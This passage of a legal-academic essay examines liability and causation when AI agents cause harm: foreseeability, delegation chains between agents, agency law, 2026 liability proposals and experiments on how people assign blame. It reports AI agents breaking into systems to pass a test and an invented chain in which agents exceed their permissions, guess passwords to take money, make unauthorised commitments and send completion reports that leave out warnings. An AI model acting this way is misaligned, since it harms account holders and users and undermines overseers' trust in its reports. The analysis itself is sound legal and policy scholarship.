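
Which later harms the Hugging Face breach makes foreseeable depends again on how the breach is described. After the breach, it is foreseeable that agents will break into systems in order to pass a test. The breach also gives people some reason to expect break-ins by agents with other hard goals, such as the agent in case B, because the agents in both cases treat other people's security as an obstacle. It gives them much less reason to expect a shopping agent to defraud a stranger. If a court described the breach simply as "misbehaviour", almost every later harm would be foreseeable, and the test would no longer distinguish foreseeable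 harms from unforeseeable ones.

Safety tests can give a more exact warning. A developer whose agent broke into a simulated bank in 4 of 1,000 trials knows what kind of harm to expect and roughly how often. Simulated trials may overstate or understate what happens in real use, but the developer would need some reason to ignore them. Because test results can make harm foreseeable, they add to the incentive Ramakrishnan describes not to investigate risks. METR's investigators were aware of a version of this incentive, and admit that while editing their report they considered that the report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in.

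Publicity also affects users and deployers. A user who has never heard of an agent breaking into anything may be blameless in case B, but a bank or hospital that buys thousands of agents should know what the developers have disclosed. As such incidents become common knowledge, even private users will have more reason to limit what an agent may do. Under the Taskforce's statement, a person who is harmed after ignoring a warning or failing to step in when errors first appeared may receive reduced damages. The account holders in case B did neither, so this rule would not reduce what they could claim.

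As incidents accumulate, developers will less often be able to argue that an agent's act was unforeseeable, and their defence will depend more on whether they took reasonable precautions.

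## What happens when AI systems delegate to other AI systems

In case B, a single agent receives the request for money and breaks into the accounts, but many agents now hand parts of their work to sub-agents. Mukherjee and Chang report that by early 2026, one instruction could lead a commercial programming tool to set up a team of sub-agents, some of which ran commands without asking the user to approve each one. The people behind the first agent may be several steps away from the harmful act, and the firm that runs the last agent may never have heard of the user.

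### Karnow's air-traffic controller

Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, imagined an air-traffic control system called Alef, made up of many programs in cockpits, control towers, satellites and weather stations. Aircraft manufacturers wrote some of the programs, pilots wrote others, and Alef's own programs created still others. The programs constantly join and leave the system and change one another's data. In one example of a bad decision, Alef starts sending planes closer to obstacles because ground-collision warnings usually sound long before a crash is near.

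Suppose a plane then hits a mountain. Many of the programs may be but-for causes of the crash, but Karnow argues that a court could not find a proximate cause, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen this particular error. He thinks courts should treat the error as a superseding cause, like an unexpected storm. He also thinks a court can't choose among the but-for causes when the programs change from moment to moment and none of them alone produced the error.

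Karnow's remedy is a "Turing Registry". Developers would submit their agents for testing and pay a premium, which would be higher for more intelligent agents because they act in more varied and less predictable ways. The Registry would put an encrypted certificate in each agent it approved, and airlines, hotels and others would let only certified agents into their systems. If a certified agent was a cause in fact of an accident, the Registry would pay without determining fault or proximate cause. Karnow expected some lawsuits to continue, including claims by people outside the scheme, and thought agents' reliability would be hard to check.

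The Registry would compensate people well, but it undermines part of the argument for it. To set a premium, the Registry must estimate how often agents of a certain type will do harm, and if it can do that, the developer can foresee that kind of harm too. Karnow accepts that liability depends on whether the type of harm was foreseeable, and a plane crash is an obvious result of faulty air-traffic control.

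Sorting out the causes is a more serious difficulty, though Alef is an extreme case because its programs all act on one another at once. When one agent delegates to another, there is at least an order to follow, because one made a request and the other received it.

### A delegation chain, step by step

Suppose the user in case B runs a small business and tells the agent, "Get me some money, but stay within the law, and ask me before you do anything involving a bank." The user also gives the agent access to view the business's bank account. This main agent decides to chase six unpaid invoices and sends the job to a collections agent run by a second firm, with the message "Recover $20,000 from these customers by Friday." The collections agent finds what appear to be the customers' bank accounts and passes the last step to a payments agent run by a third firm, telling it, "Transfer the amounts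 owed from these accounts. You are authorised." The payments agent guesses the passwords and takes the money, including from two accounts that belong to strangers with similar names.

At the first handoff, the main agent left out both of the user's conditions, perhaps because they seemed to have little to do with invoices. The later agents never received the conditions, so they could not obey them. The permission also expanded as agents passed it on. The user had let one agent look at one account, and by the end another agent had apparent authority to empty six accounts.

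The payments agent recorded that two of the names didn't match, but the collections agent left out this warning and reported back up the chain only that the work was complete. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, includes a sample of the kind of report one agent might send another, which states that a sub-task is complete, gives it a quality score of 0.87 and lists the computing time used. A report like that would leave out any doubt about whose accounts they were.

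Tomašev and colleagues also suggest why every agent in such a chain might follow its instructions without question. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without much thought. Today's AI systems generally comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through many agents. Splitting up a task also hides its purpose. "Transfer the amounts owed" looks like bookkeeping to an agent that sees nothing else. A dishonest user can exploit this by dividing a crime into pieces that each look harmless.

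### Unlikely at every link, likely in the chain

Take an invented chain of ten links, each with a 5% chance of departing from its instructions. If the links are independent, the chance that all ten do as they were told is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance that at least one departs is therefore

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If ten AI agents in a delegation chain each independently follow instructions 95% of the time, whoever put the chain together should expect at least one departure in about two runs out of five, even though each firm can truthfully report the 95% rate for its own agent. With twenty agents, the chance of at least one departure rises to about 64%.

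Most departures will do no harm. If one departure in a hundred leads to a break-in, a single run of the chain has about a 0.5% chance of causing one. As with a rare fault in a single agent, a company that sells thousands of runs has far more reason to expect a break-in than a user who runs the chain once.

The 40% figure assumes that the links fail independently, which may not be true. Several agents may run on the same model, and agents that can exchange messages, like those that breached Hugging Face, may copy one another's departures. If all ten links always failed together, the chance of at least one departure would drop to 5%, the same as for one link, but each departure would involve all ten.

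For a less extreme and more realistic case, suppose a request has a 1% chance of triggering a flaw that all ten agents share, while each agent still departs 5% of the time overall. The chance of at least one departure falls only a little, to about 34%. The chance that all ten depart together rises from about one in ten trillion to slightly more than one in a hundred.

Whether agents share an underlying model matters most when one is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If a checking agent misses one mistake in ten, it cuts a 5% risk of an uncaught mistake to 0.5%. If the checker is a copy of the agent it checks, with the same blind spot, it may catch nothing and leave the risk at 5%. Tomašev and colleagues warn about dependence on a few underlying models, which they call "cognitive monoculture". A firm that has a model check its own work has taken a much weaker precaution than it may claim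 before a jury.

### When the agents are people

Agency law has long covered delegation between humans. Suppose the user had hired a lawyer to recover the debts, and the lawyer, with the user's permission, had taken on a debt collector. Under section 2351 of the California Civil Code, the collector, as a lawfully appointed sub-agent, would represent the user just as the lawyer does, so any agreement the collector made with a customer within its authority would bind the user. Under the same section, customers couldn't hold the lawyer liable for what the collector did, though the lawyer could presumably still be liable for choosing the collector carelessly or giving misleading instructions.

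Here a longer chain does relieve someone of liability, but the customers can still hold others to account. The collector is liable for his own wrongs. The user may also be liable for them, depending largely on how much control the user had over how the collector worked.

An AI agent doesn't fit this scheme. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship in which one "person" agrees to act for another "person" and does so. AI systems are not legal persons, so the main agent is not an agent in this sense, and the collections agent is not a sub-agent. The rule that protects the lawyer therefore can't protect the main agent, which can't be sued in any case. The rule also gives no obvious protection to the company that made the main agent.

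The companies, however, are legal persons. If the user authorised the main agent to hire outside help, the user may in effect have appointed the second firm, and the second firm may have appointed the third. The second firm could then try to rely on section 2351. Whether it succeeded would depend on the contracts and on what the user had authorised. By contrast, when one company's product creates ten copies of itself, there is no new legal person to share the liability.

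Two papers identify deeper problems with the comparison. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that agency law assumes a relationship between two parties, whereas an AI agent's user and the companies that train, host and adapt it all shape its behaviour. The threat of liability also can't deter the agent itself. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have worked hard on getting an agent to do what its user wants and no more, but have thought much less about loyalty and about the other people the agent deals with. In the invoice chain, those other people are the account holders, and perfect obedience would have protected them only because this user was honest.

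### Three proposals

Three proposals from 2026 offer courts or developers approaches better suited to AI agents. Each helps in analyzing the invoice chain, but none focuses mainly on account holders facing three separate firms.

Under Mukherjee and Chang's "Operational Agency" approach, a court would draw a graph linking the people, companies and AI systems involved, with arrows for instructions, design choices and the creation of sub-agents. The court would weight each arrow as heavy, moderate or light, using evidence about the goal a system was built to pursue, the risks it could predict and the safeguards it had. Because an AI system can't be liable, the court would use this evidence to judge the people who shaped the system.

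In the paper's market report example, the user's arrow is light because the request was innocent. It is lighter still if the product never showed that it had created sub-agents to copy protected material. The user's ignorance is then "structurally guaranteed by the developer's design choices", and the developer can't argue that the user broke the causal chain by failing to step in. This seems right, because a company shouldn't gain a defence by keeping its customer ignorant. The user's arrow would be heavy, however, if the user had told the system to get round a competitor's access restrictions.

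If the main agent hid its handoffs, the user in the invoice chain has the same protection. The position of the main agent's developer is less clear. In the market-report example, one system creates the other, so both have the same developer. In the invoice chain, the note about the mismatched names is in the third firm's records. Mukherjee and Chang would treat a developer as knowing about risks that its own system flagged, which covers the third firm. Their rule covers the first firm only if that firm should have asked to see such warnings. There is a good case that it should have, since it chose to send its customers' work to outsiders and could have picked ones that reported properly.

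Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, assigns liability according to how the person and the AI system were working together when the harmful step occurred. If the person controlled every step, the system was a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the person set the goal and the agent chose the means, Yao compares the person to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for methods they didn't control. Liability instead tends to fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent its powers without suitable limits. If the agent abandoned the person's goal for another one, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a departure so great that the employer is no longer liable. The agent's independent act then relieves the user of liability, but the developer is strictly liable for a defective product.

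Yao gives a real example of an agent choosing costly means. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay that, and after the organisers threatened to bar him, he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised means to an authorised end, and thinks an agent should have to get confirmation before making a commitment of that size.

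To tell an unauthorised means from a new goal, a court would put four questions to the records:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Do the agent's stated sub-goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, such as doing something irreversible or affecting outsiders, without asking?

For the invoice chain, the answers seem to be yes, yes, no and yes. The theft was an unauthorised way of getting the user money, so the firms seem more likely to be liable than the user.

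But the third answer depends on whose message the court starts from. The transfers were plainly unauthorised under the user's instructions, yet they were exactly what the collections agent had told the payments agent to do. Yao built the test for one person and one agent, and says only that longer chains will complicate the evidence. It would make sense to judge each defendant by the message that defendant sent or received. The user's conditions would then protect the user, and the word "authorised" would give the third firm a partial excuse. However, a firm whose agent has to guess a password has good reason to doubt that anybody authorised the transfers.

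Tomašev and colleagues focus on making delegation chains fail less often. They propose that authority should shrink at every handoff, with each agent passing on only the permissions that a sub-task needs. Under that rule, the collections agent would have received the invoices and nothing that looked like power over a bank account. Each agent should still answer for everything it was asked to do, and agents "cannot absolve themselves of accountability by blaming subcontractors". If the third link fails, the first claims against the second, and the second claims against the third.

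In a chain of three agents, the first usually can't watch the third directly. The second therefore checks the third's work and sends the first a signed report, and the first checks how well the second does its checking. Where a chain gets long or the stakes get high, the paper proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority.

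A firebreak before the first bank transfer would probably have prevented the theft, because the user would have seen the request for approval and refused it. Such requests would be less effective if they came too often. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people who receive constant alerts start approving them without reading, and that a person can end up in the chain only to take the blame.

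Taken literally, the proposal also makes AI agents liable, although they are not persons and own nothing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put up money before they start work, but a person or company has to supply it. The scheme works much better if "agent" means "the firm behind the agent", but liability still follows the contracts from one link to the next. The user has a contract with the first firm and can claim under it. The account holders have no contract with anyone in the chain, so they can't use these rules to work out whom to sue.

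### Whether a longer chain can relieve anyone

If no single agent in a chain could relieve the people behind it of responsibility, then on Hart and Honoré's test, ten such agents together couldn't either. The test requires somebody's free, deliberate and informed act, and combining ten acts that each fall short doesn't produce one. Delegation may even make it harder for an agent's act to pass, because each agent has information about only its own part of the task. The payments agent, for example, had no information about the user's insistence on staying within the law.

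Adding a human to the chain is different from adding another program. If the collections agent had hired a freelancer who could see that the accounts belonged to strangers and stole from them anyway, the freelancer's choice might well break the causal chain to an honest user, however many programs came before it.

The length of the chain can matter more under the foreseeability test, because a series of small, ordinary misunderstandings can end in something nobody would have predicted. Karnow gives a real example from the 1990s. A hard drive controller worked well in most circumstances but sometimes corrupted data when used with a new operating system, though not with others of the same type. Karnow argues that no reasonable person would have predicted the failure, and that there was therefore no basis for holding either maker liable.

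Even then, people are relieved of responsibility because they could not reasonably have expected the act, and the number of links is only evidence of how unexpected it was. That evidence helps some defendants and hurts others. A user who doesn't know that sub-agents exist has less reason to expect one to rob strangers. A company that designed a ten-link chain knows that long chains often go astray, so each link it adds makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected a sub-agent to depart from its instructions.

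If the length of the chain mattered in itself, a company could gain a defence by adding a program that passed on each request unchanged. Hardly anyone would accept that as a legal rule, although describing an AI system as two components lowers the blame people assign to its user. In California, AB 316 would also bar all three firms in the invoice chain from blaming an AI system's autonomy, though each could still blame the others' carelessness.

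### Proving which link failed

The account holders may know that one of the three firms was careless but lack the evidence to show which. Someone is still responsible in that case.

Courts have occasionally helped claimants in this position. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men fired guns and one bullet hit the victim, but nobody could tell whose it was. California's highest court held both men liable unless one could prove the bullet wasn't his. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman harmed by the drug DES couldn't identify the manufacturer, so the same court let her recover from each company according to its market share, unless the company could prove its product wasn't responsible. Karnow notes that courts don't often shift the burden of proof this way.

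*Summers* is the more useful precedent for the invoice chain, though both men in that case had been careless, whereas one or two of the three firms may have done nothing wrong. Market-share liability would not help, because the companies in *Sindell* sold the same drug, while the three agents did different jobs and could fail in different ways.

Yao would shift the burden for another reason. A developer or deployer that controls the recording system should keep tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals. If those records are missing or incomplete, a court could presume that they would have hurt the company's case, or require the company to prove its case. This is fair to careful firms, which can protect themselves by keeping good records, and it stops firms from benefiting from bad ones.

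Better records of authority would also help. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital credential that a human owner issues to a particular agent, stating what it may do and for how long. The credential expires automatically, and the owner can cancel it early. In the invoice chain, such credentials could prove that the user never gave anyone permission to take money from other people's accounts. A court would still need the messages themselves to see where the words "stay within the law" disappeared.

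Even with complete records, the account holders might recover nothing. The records could show that every firm had tested its agent properly, and that the theft came from several small errors of a kind that careful firms can't entirely prevent. A negligence claim would then fail because nobody had been careless. Karnow's Registry would still pay the account holders, provided that one of the agents had a certificate.

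## How people divide causation and blame between humans and AI

Judges often say that they decide causation by common sense. Summers (2018) collects examples in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, including a 1942 judgment in which Lord Wright wrote that courts should understand causation as "the man in the street" does, and not as a scientist or a metaphysician would. Hart and Honoré took such remarks seriously, and claimed that ordinary people and courts both give free and deliberate human acts a special place among causes. Sometimes ordinary people decide causation themselves, as the jury had to in *Wallace*. How people judge an AI agent's act may therefore affect the outcome of a case, whatever philosophers conclude about the agent's freedom.

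Hart and Honoré relied mostly on their own sense of how people talk. Critics objected, but Summers notes that they offered no better evidence. Psychologists have since tested some of the claims. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, and just as the fire is dying, B deliberately pours petrol on it and the forest burns down. They thought that people would call B's act the cause, but would trace the fire back to A if a light breeze had revived it. When McClure and colleagues tested versions of this story, participants gave a higher causal rating to a person who revived the flames than to wind that did so.

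People also tend to see rule-breakers as causes. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist later needs a pen but has none left. Professors and assistants both usually take pens, but only assistants are allowed to. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants' average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 2.2, compared with −1.2 for the assistant. This matters in case B, where only the agent breaks a rule.

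None of this can settle who ought to be responsible. Summers points out that getting from how people judge to how courts should judge takes a further argument, and that Hart and Honoré allowed that we might want to abandon common sense once we understood it. There is also some evidence that people's views about blame influence what they call a cause. If jurors first decide whom to blame and then call that person the cause, their view of causation can't independently support the blame.

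### Chains made up of people

Most of this research is about humans. *Judgments of cause and blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008) found that when a sequence of events ended badly, people rated intentional acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional acts or physical events.

Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) studied a human version of case A in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*. They told 90 people in the UK about Adam, who instructs Ben to attack Veronica. Ben does so, and she dies. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave Ben an average of 90 for causal responsibility and Adam 75. They also rated Ben slightly more blameworthy, at 91 to Adam's 83.

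In another study of 136 people, researchers varied what each man intended. When Adam wanted Veronica dead, participants held them about equally responsible. When Adam only told Ben to "rough up" Veronica, Adam's rating fell to 80 and Ben's was 95. It made no detectable difference whether Ben then killed her deliberately or by accident.

That last result fits badly with Hart and Honoré's account of common sense. Under their test, Ben's deliberate decision to kill should relieve Adam of far more responsibility than an accident during the beating Adam ordered. Participants seem to have focused instead on what Adam wanted. Cheung and colleagues conclude that unforeseeable later acts weaken the causal chain in people's minds without breaking it. Adam's score of 80 is far from a break, but he had ordered a violent assault, which makes him much guiltier than someone who asks for money.

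### When an AI agent takes the last step

The closest evidence on cases A, B and C comes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). Carro and Lagnado ran five studies with about 690 people in the UK and the US. Each participant read one short story in which someone hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, causing millions of dollars in losses. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the losses, how much it was to blame, and how far it could have foreseen the losses. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

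In the first study, 50 people read that a user named Henry Brown asked a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly" and that the system decided on its own to hack the bank. They rated the AI higher than Brown on causation (80 to 42), blame (78 to 45) and ability to foresee the result (68 to 38).

The table shows average ratings from the other four studies. In each cell, the first number is for causation and the second is for blame.

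| What happens in the story | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking (case A) | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | |
| User asks only for money (case B) | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | |
| AI chooses both goal and means (case C) | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | |
| AI orders the hacking and a human does it | 84 / 87 | 56 / 57 | |
| AI asks only for money and a human decides to hack | 93 / 94 | 27 / 26 | |
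| Case A, with a developer who ignored test results | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
| Case B, with a developer who tested too little | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |
| Case A, with the AI described as two components | 89 / 93 | language model 52 / 48; tool 57 / 50 | |
| Case B, with the AI described as two components | 25 / 28 | language model 69 / 70; tool 78 / 79 | |

The first three rows come from one study, with just over 50 people reading each version. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants rated him well above the AI. In Cheung and colleagues' story, where both parties were human, the one who obeyed was rated higher. People seem to regard an obedient AI as more like an instrument than an obedient human is, which matches how the instrument view treats case A.

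When Brown asked only for money, the order reversed. His causal rating was 31 points lower than in case A, and the AI's was about 18 points higher. This is roughly what we would expect if people thought the AI's choice took over some of the responsibility, as a human assistant's might. But participants still rated Brown at 51. Carro and Lagnado's participants, like Cheung and colleagues', gave the more distant person a lower rating but still treated him as relevant.

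Carro and Lagnado attribute the reversal mainly to the AI's autonomy. The ratings for case C give some reason to doubt that this fully explains it.

The ratings hardly differ between cases B and C, even though the AI has far more autonomy in case C, where it decides for itself to seek money and influence after Brown mentions his political ambitions. Case B differs from case A in two ways, since the AI has a choice and Brown is no longer a criminal. The similar ratings in cases B and C suggest that Brown's innocence accounts for much of the reversal, just as Adam's intention mattered more than Ben's.

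The participants' explanations in the first study don't show which of these accounts is right. About 26% referred to intent or foreseeability, 20% to autonomy and 18% to a broken norm.

### Swapping the human and the AI

In the third study, 160 people read stories in which the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. When a "rogue" AI ordered him to infiltrate the bank, they rated his causation at 84 and the AI's at 56. Brown's rating was almost the same whether he gave the order or obeyed it, and in both versions it was well above the AI's.

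The gap was largest when the AI asked only for money and Brown decided to hack the bank. People rated Brown 93 and the AI 27. An AI that made the same decision in case B got 80, and the human who made the same innocent request got 51. In both roles, people rated the human higher than the AI for doing the same thing.

In case B, people assign the AI a large part in the harm, but less than they assign a human who makes the same choice. This is a problem for the view that common sense treats an AI agent as a full intervening agent. However, Carro and Lagnado did not test the most useful comparison, a version in which Brown asks a *human* assistant for money and the assistant robs the bank. If Brown got about 51 there too, an AI's choice would relieve him as much as a person's does, whereas if he got 25, it would relieve him less.

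### Adding a developer or a second component

The fourth study added the AI's developer. In its version of case A, the developer's safety tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In its version of case B, the developer had not tested the AI properly, and Brown went grocery shopping while the AI worked.

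Participants judged both developers severely. In case B, they gave the developer a blame rating of 82, significantly higher than the rating for the AI that did the hacking. They gave the developer that skipped proper testing about the same causation and blame ratings as the one that tested and ignored the results. That is mildly reassuring, because developers have an incentive not to look for dangers. But participants thought the developer without good test results was less able to foresee the harm (62 against 81), and a lawyer could use that difference where liability depends on foreseeability. The two stories also differ in what Brown asked for, so comparing them doesn't isolate how people judge a developer's ignorance.

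Carro and Lagnado report that adding a developer to case B lowered Brown's causal rating from 51 to 38 but did not significantly change the AI's rating. In the fifth study, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown's rating in case B was then 25, about half its earlier value, although his request was identical. In case A, the extra component made little difference.

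Both comparisons have a weakness. The version where Brown got 51 ends with him explaining in court that he wanted the money to launch a political campaign. That explanation may have made him look worse, and the later versions omit it. The first study also omits it, and he got 42 there. Compared with 42, adding the developer lowers Brown's causal rating by only four points, which could easily be chance, but describing the AI as two components still lowers it by 17.

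The effect of components therefore looks more robust than the effect of a developer, but it is also harder to justify. A careless developer is another person who did something wrong, which gives at least some reason to reconsider Brown's part, whereas dividing one machine into two adds no wrongdoer. If jurors react as these participants did, a user's lawyer could help the client just by drawing a more detailed diagram of the software. A delegation chain would give the lawyer many more components to draw, though Carro and Lagnado did not test one.

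### Studies that give the AI less blame

Other researchers have found people much less willing to blame an AI. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for incidents based on real events, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. On average, they gave the programmer 40%, the company 35%, the government 17% and the AI 8%.

People who attributed more of a mind to the AI gave it a larger share of responsibility. To test whether attributing a mind to the AI caused this, Joo gave some AI systems a personality. In one experiment, with 101 people, giving the AI the personality of a fun-loving guitarist called Tony raised its share of responsibility from 6% to 10% and lowered the company's from 29% to 23%.

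That result is fragile. Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and neither difference would have reached the usual threshold for significance in a two-tailed test. The shares also had to total 100%, so giving the AI more blame meant giving someone else less. When Joo let 163 people rate each party separately, a personality still raised the AI's blame but did not significantly lower anyone else's. It is too early to conclude that a company can escape blame by giving its chatbot a personality. However, *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one, and gave an autonomous robot more blame or credit even when its autonomy had not contributed to the result.

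In every one of Joo's experiments, the AI got the smallest share of the blame, whereas Carro and Lagnado's AI got most of it in case B. Differences between the stories probably explain much of this. Photo software that mislabels a picture has made a mistake, and most people would look for whoever built it badly. Carro and Lagnado's AI considers its options and decides to commit a crime, and participants in the first three studies had no developer to rate.

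Carro and Lagnado's review of earlier work describes further disagreement. In studies of self-driving vehicles, people blamed the system more than the human. Qiao and colleagues found that people judged humans and AI about equally in healthcare. Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision in an agricultural setting. This last result agrees with the role-swapping study, though it appears to contradict case B. People may blame an AI more than a human when the two do different things in the same story, but they tend to blame the human more when each does the same thing in a separate story.

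### From ratings to verdicts

A jury could easily judge case B differently from these participants. Carro and Lagnado told participants as fact that the AI "took the initiative" and acted "autonomously". In a real trial, the developer and the user would argue at length about whether that was true, and a judge would tell the jurors what the law required. The participants only read a few paragraphs online. They were all English speakers from two rich countries, and every story was about the same bank. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that the findings may not hold elsewhere.

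The ratings are also not shares of responsibility, because participants rated each party separately. They could give both Brown and the AI 100, so an average of 51 doesn't mean that Brown was about half responsible. Individual ratings varied widely around that average. Separate scales fit Zimmerman's view of shared blame, but a court that divides damages has to make the shares add up, and it can't order the AI to pay one. In Cheung and colleagues' murder story, the choice of scale made little difference, since Ben scored higher than Adam either way. Joo's results suggest that the choice may matter more when one of the parties is a machine.

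People can give an agent a high rating for causation without giving it a high rating for blame. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) note that people can regard a marksman's shot as a cause of death and still think the shot was reasonable, if the person shot would otherwise have endangered others. In case A, people rated the AI 62 for causation but only 47 for blame. The blame rating is the better guide to whether people would hold an AI *responsible*.

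Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible even when the AI played the main part. The results show that people look for a human to hold responsible, but not that a human always deserves it. The developer in these stories had been careless or worse, so philosophers on both sides would agree that somebody was to blame. None of the five studies included the harder version of case B, in which everybody took care.

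### Vague requests and dishonest users

In Carro and Lagnado's case B, Brown is an ordinary user who makes a careless request, but a real user might be vague on purpose. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues investigated this possibility in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Their participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average, and always reporting a six would earn 60.

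The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways:

- **Reporting the rolls themselves:** about 95% were honest.
- **Writing rules:** participants told the machine exactly what to report for each possible roll, and about 75% were honest.
- **Choosing training data:** they picked one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from, and about 50% were honest.
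- **Setting a goal:** they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% were honest.

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty varied in nearly the same way. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out the dishonest act. Someone can think of turning a dial towards profit as a preference, whereas writing "if the roll is 2, report 6" is telling a lie in advance.

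People who type their requests, as most users of AI agents do, may be more honest than the dial results suggest. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans. In a similar experiment on reporting income for tax, people were slightly more willing to ask a machine than a human to cheat.

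The bigger difference was in how often the agents complied. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions calling for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Adding a firm, specific prohibition to the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance the most, while general reminders about honesty worked less well. The four models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. But wherever machines refuse less often than people, a user who gives them a dishonest order has more reason to expect the resulting harm.

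Köbis and colleagues' participants cheated most when they could set only a goal, and Carro and Lagnado's participants were most lenient towards a user, Brown, who set only a goal. They had no reason to think that Brown secretly hoped for a crime, and Adam's ratings suggest that they would have judged Brown more harshly if they had. In a real case, jurors may have little evidence beyond the request. If they take its vagueness as a sign of innocence, they will sometimes excuse people who wanted a crime and were vague to avoid asking for it.

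What a user knew when choosing an agent may be better evidence of intent than the instructions they gave it, because a user who picks an agent known to be dishonest can get dishonest results without asking for them. In another of Köbis and colleagues' experiments, participants picked an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.
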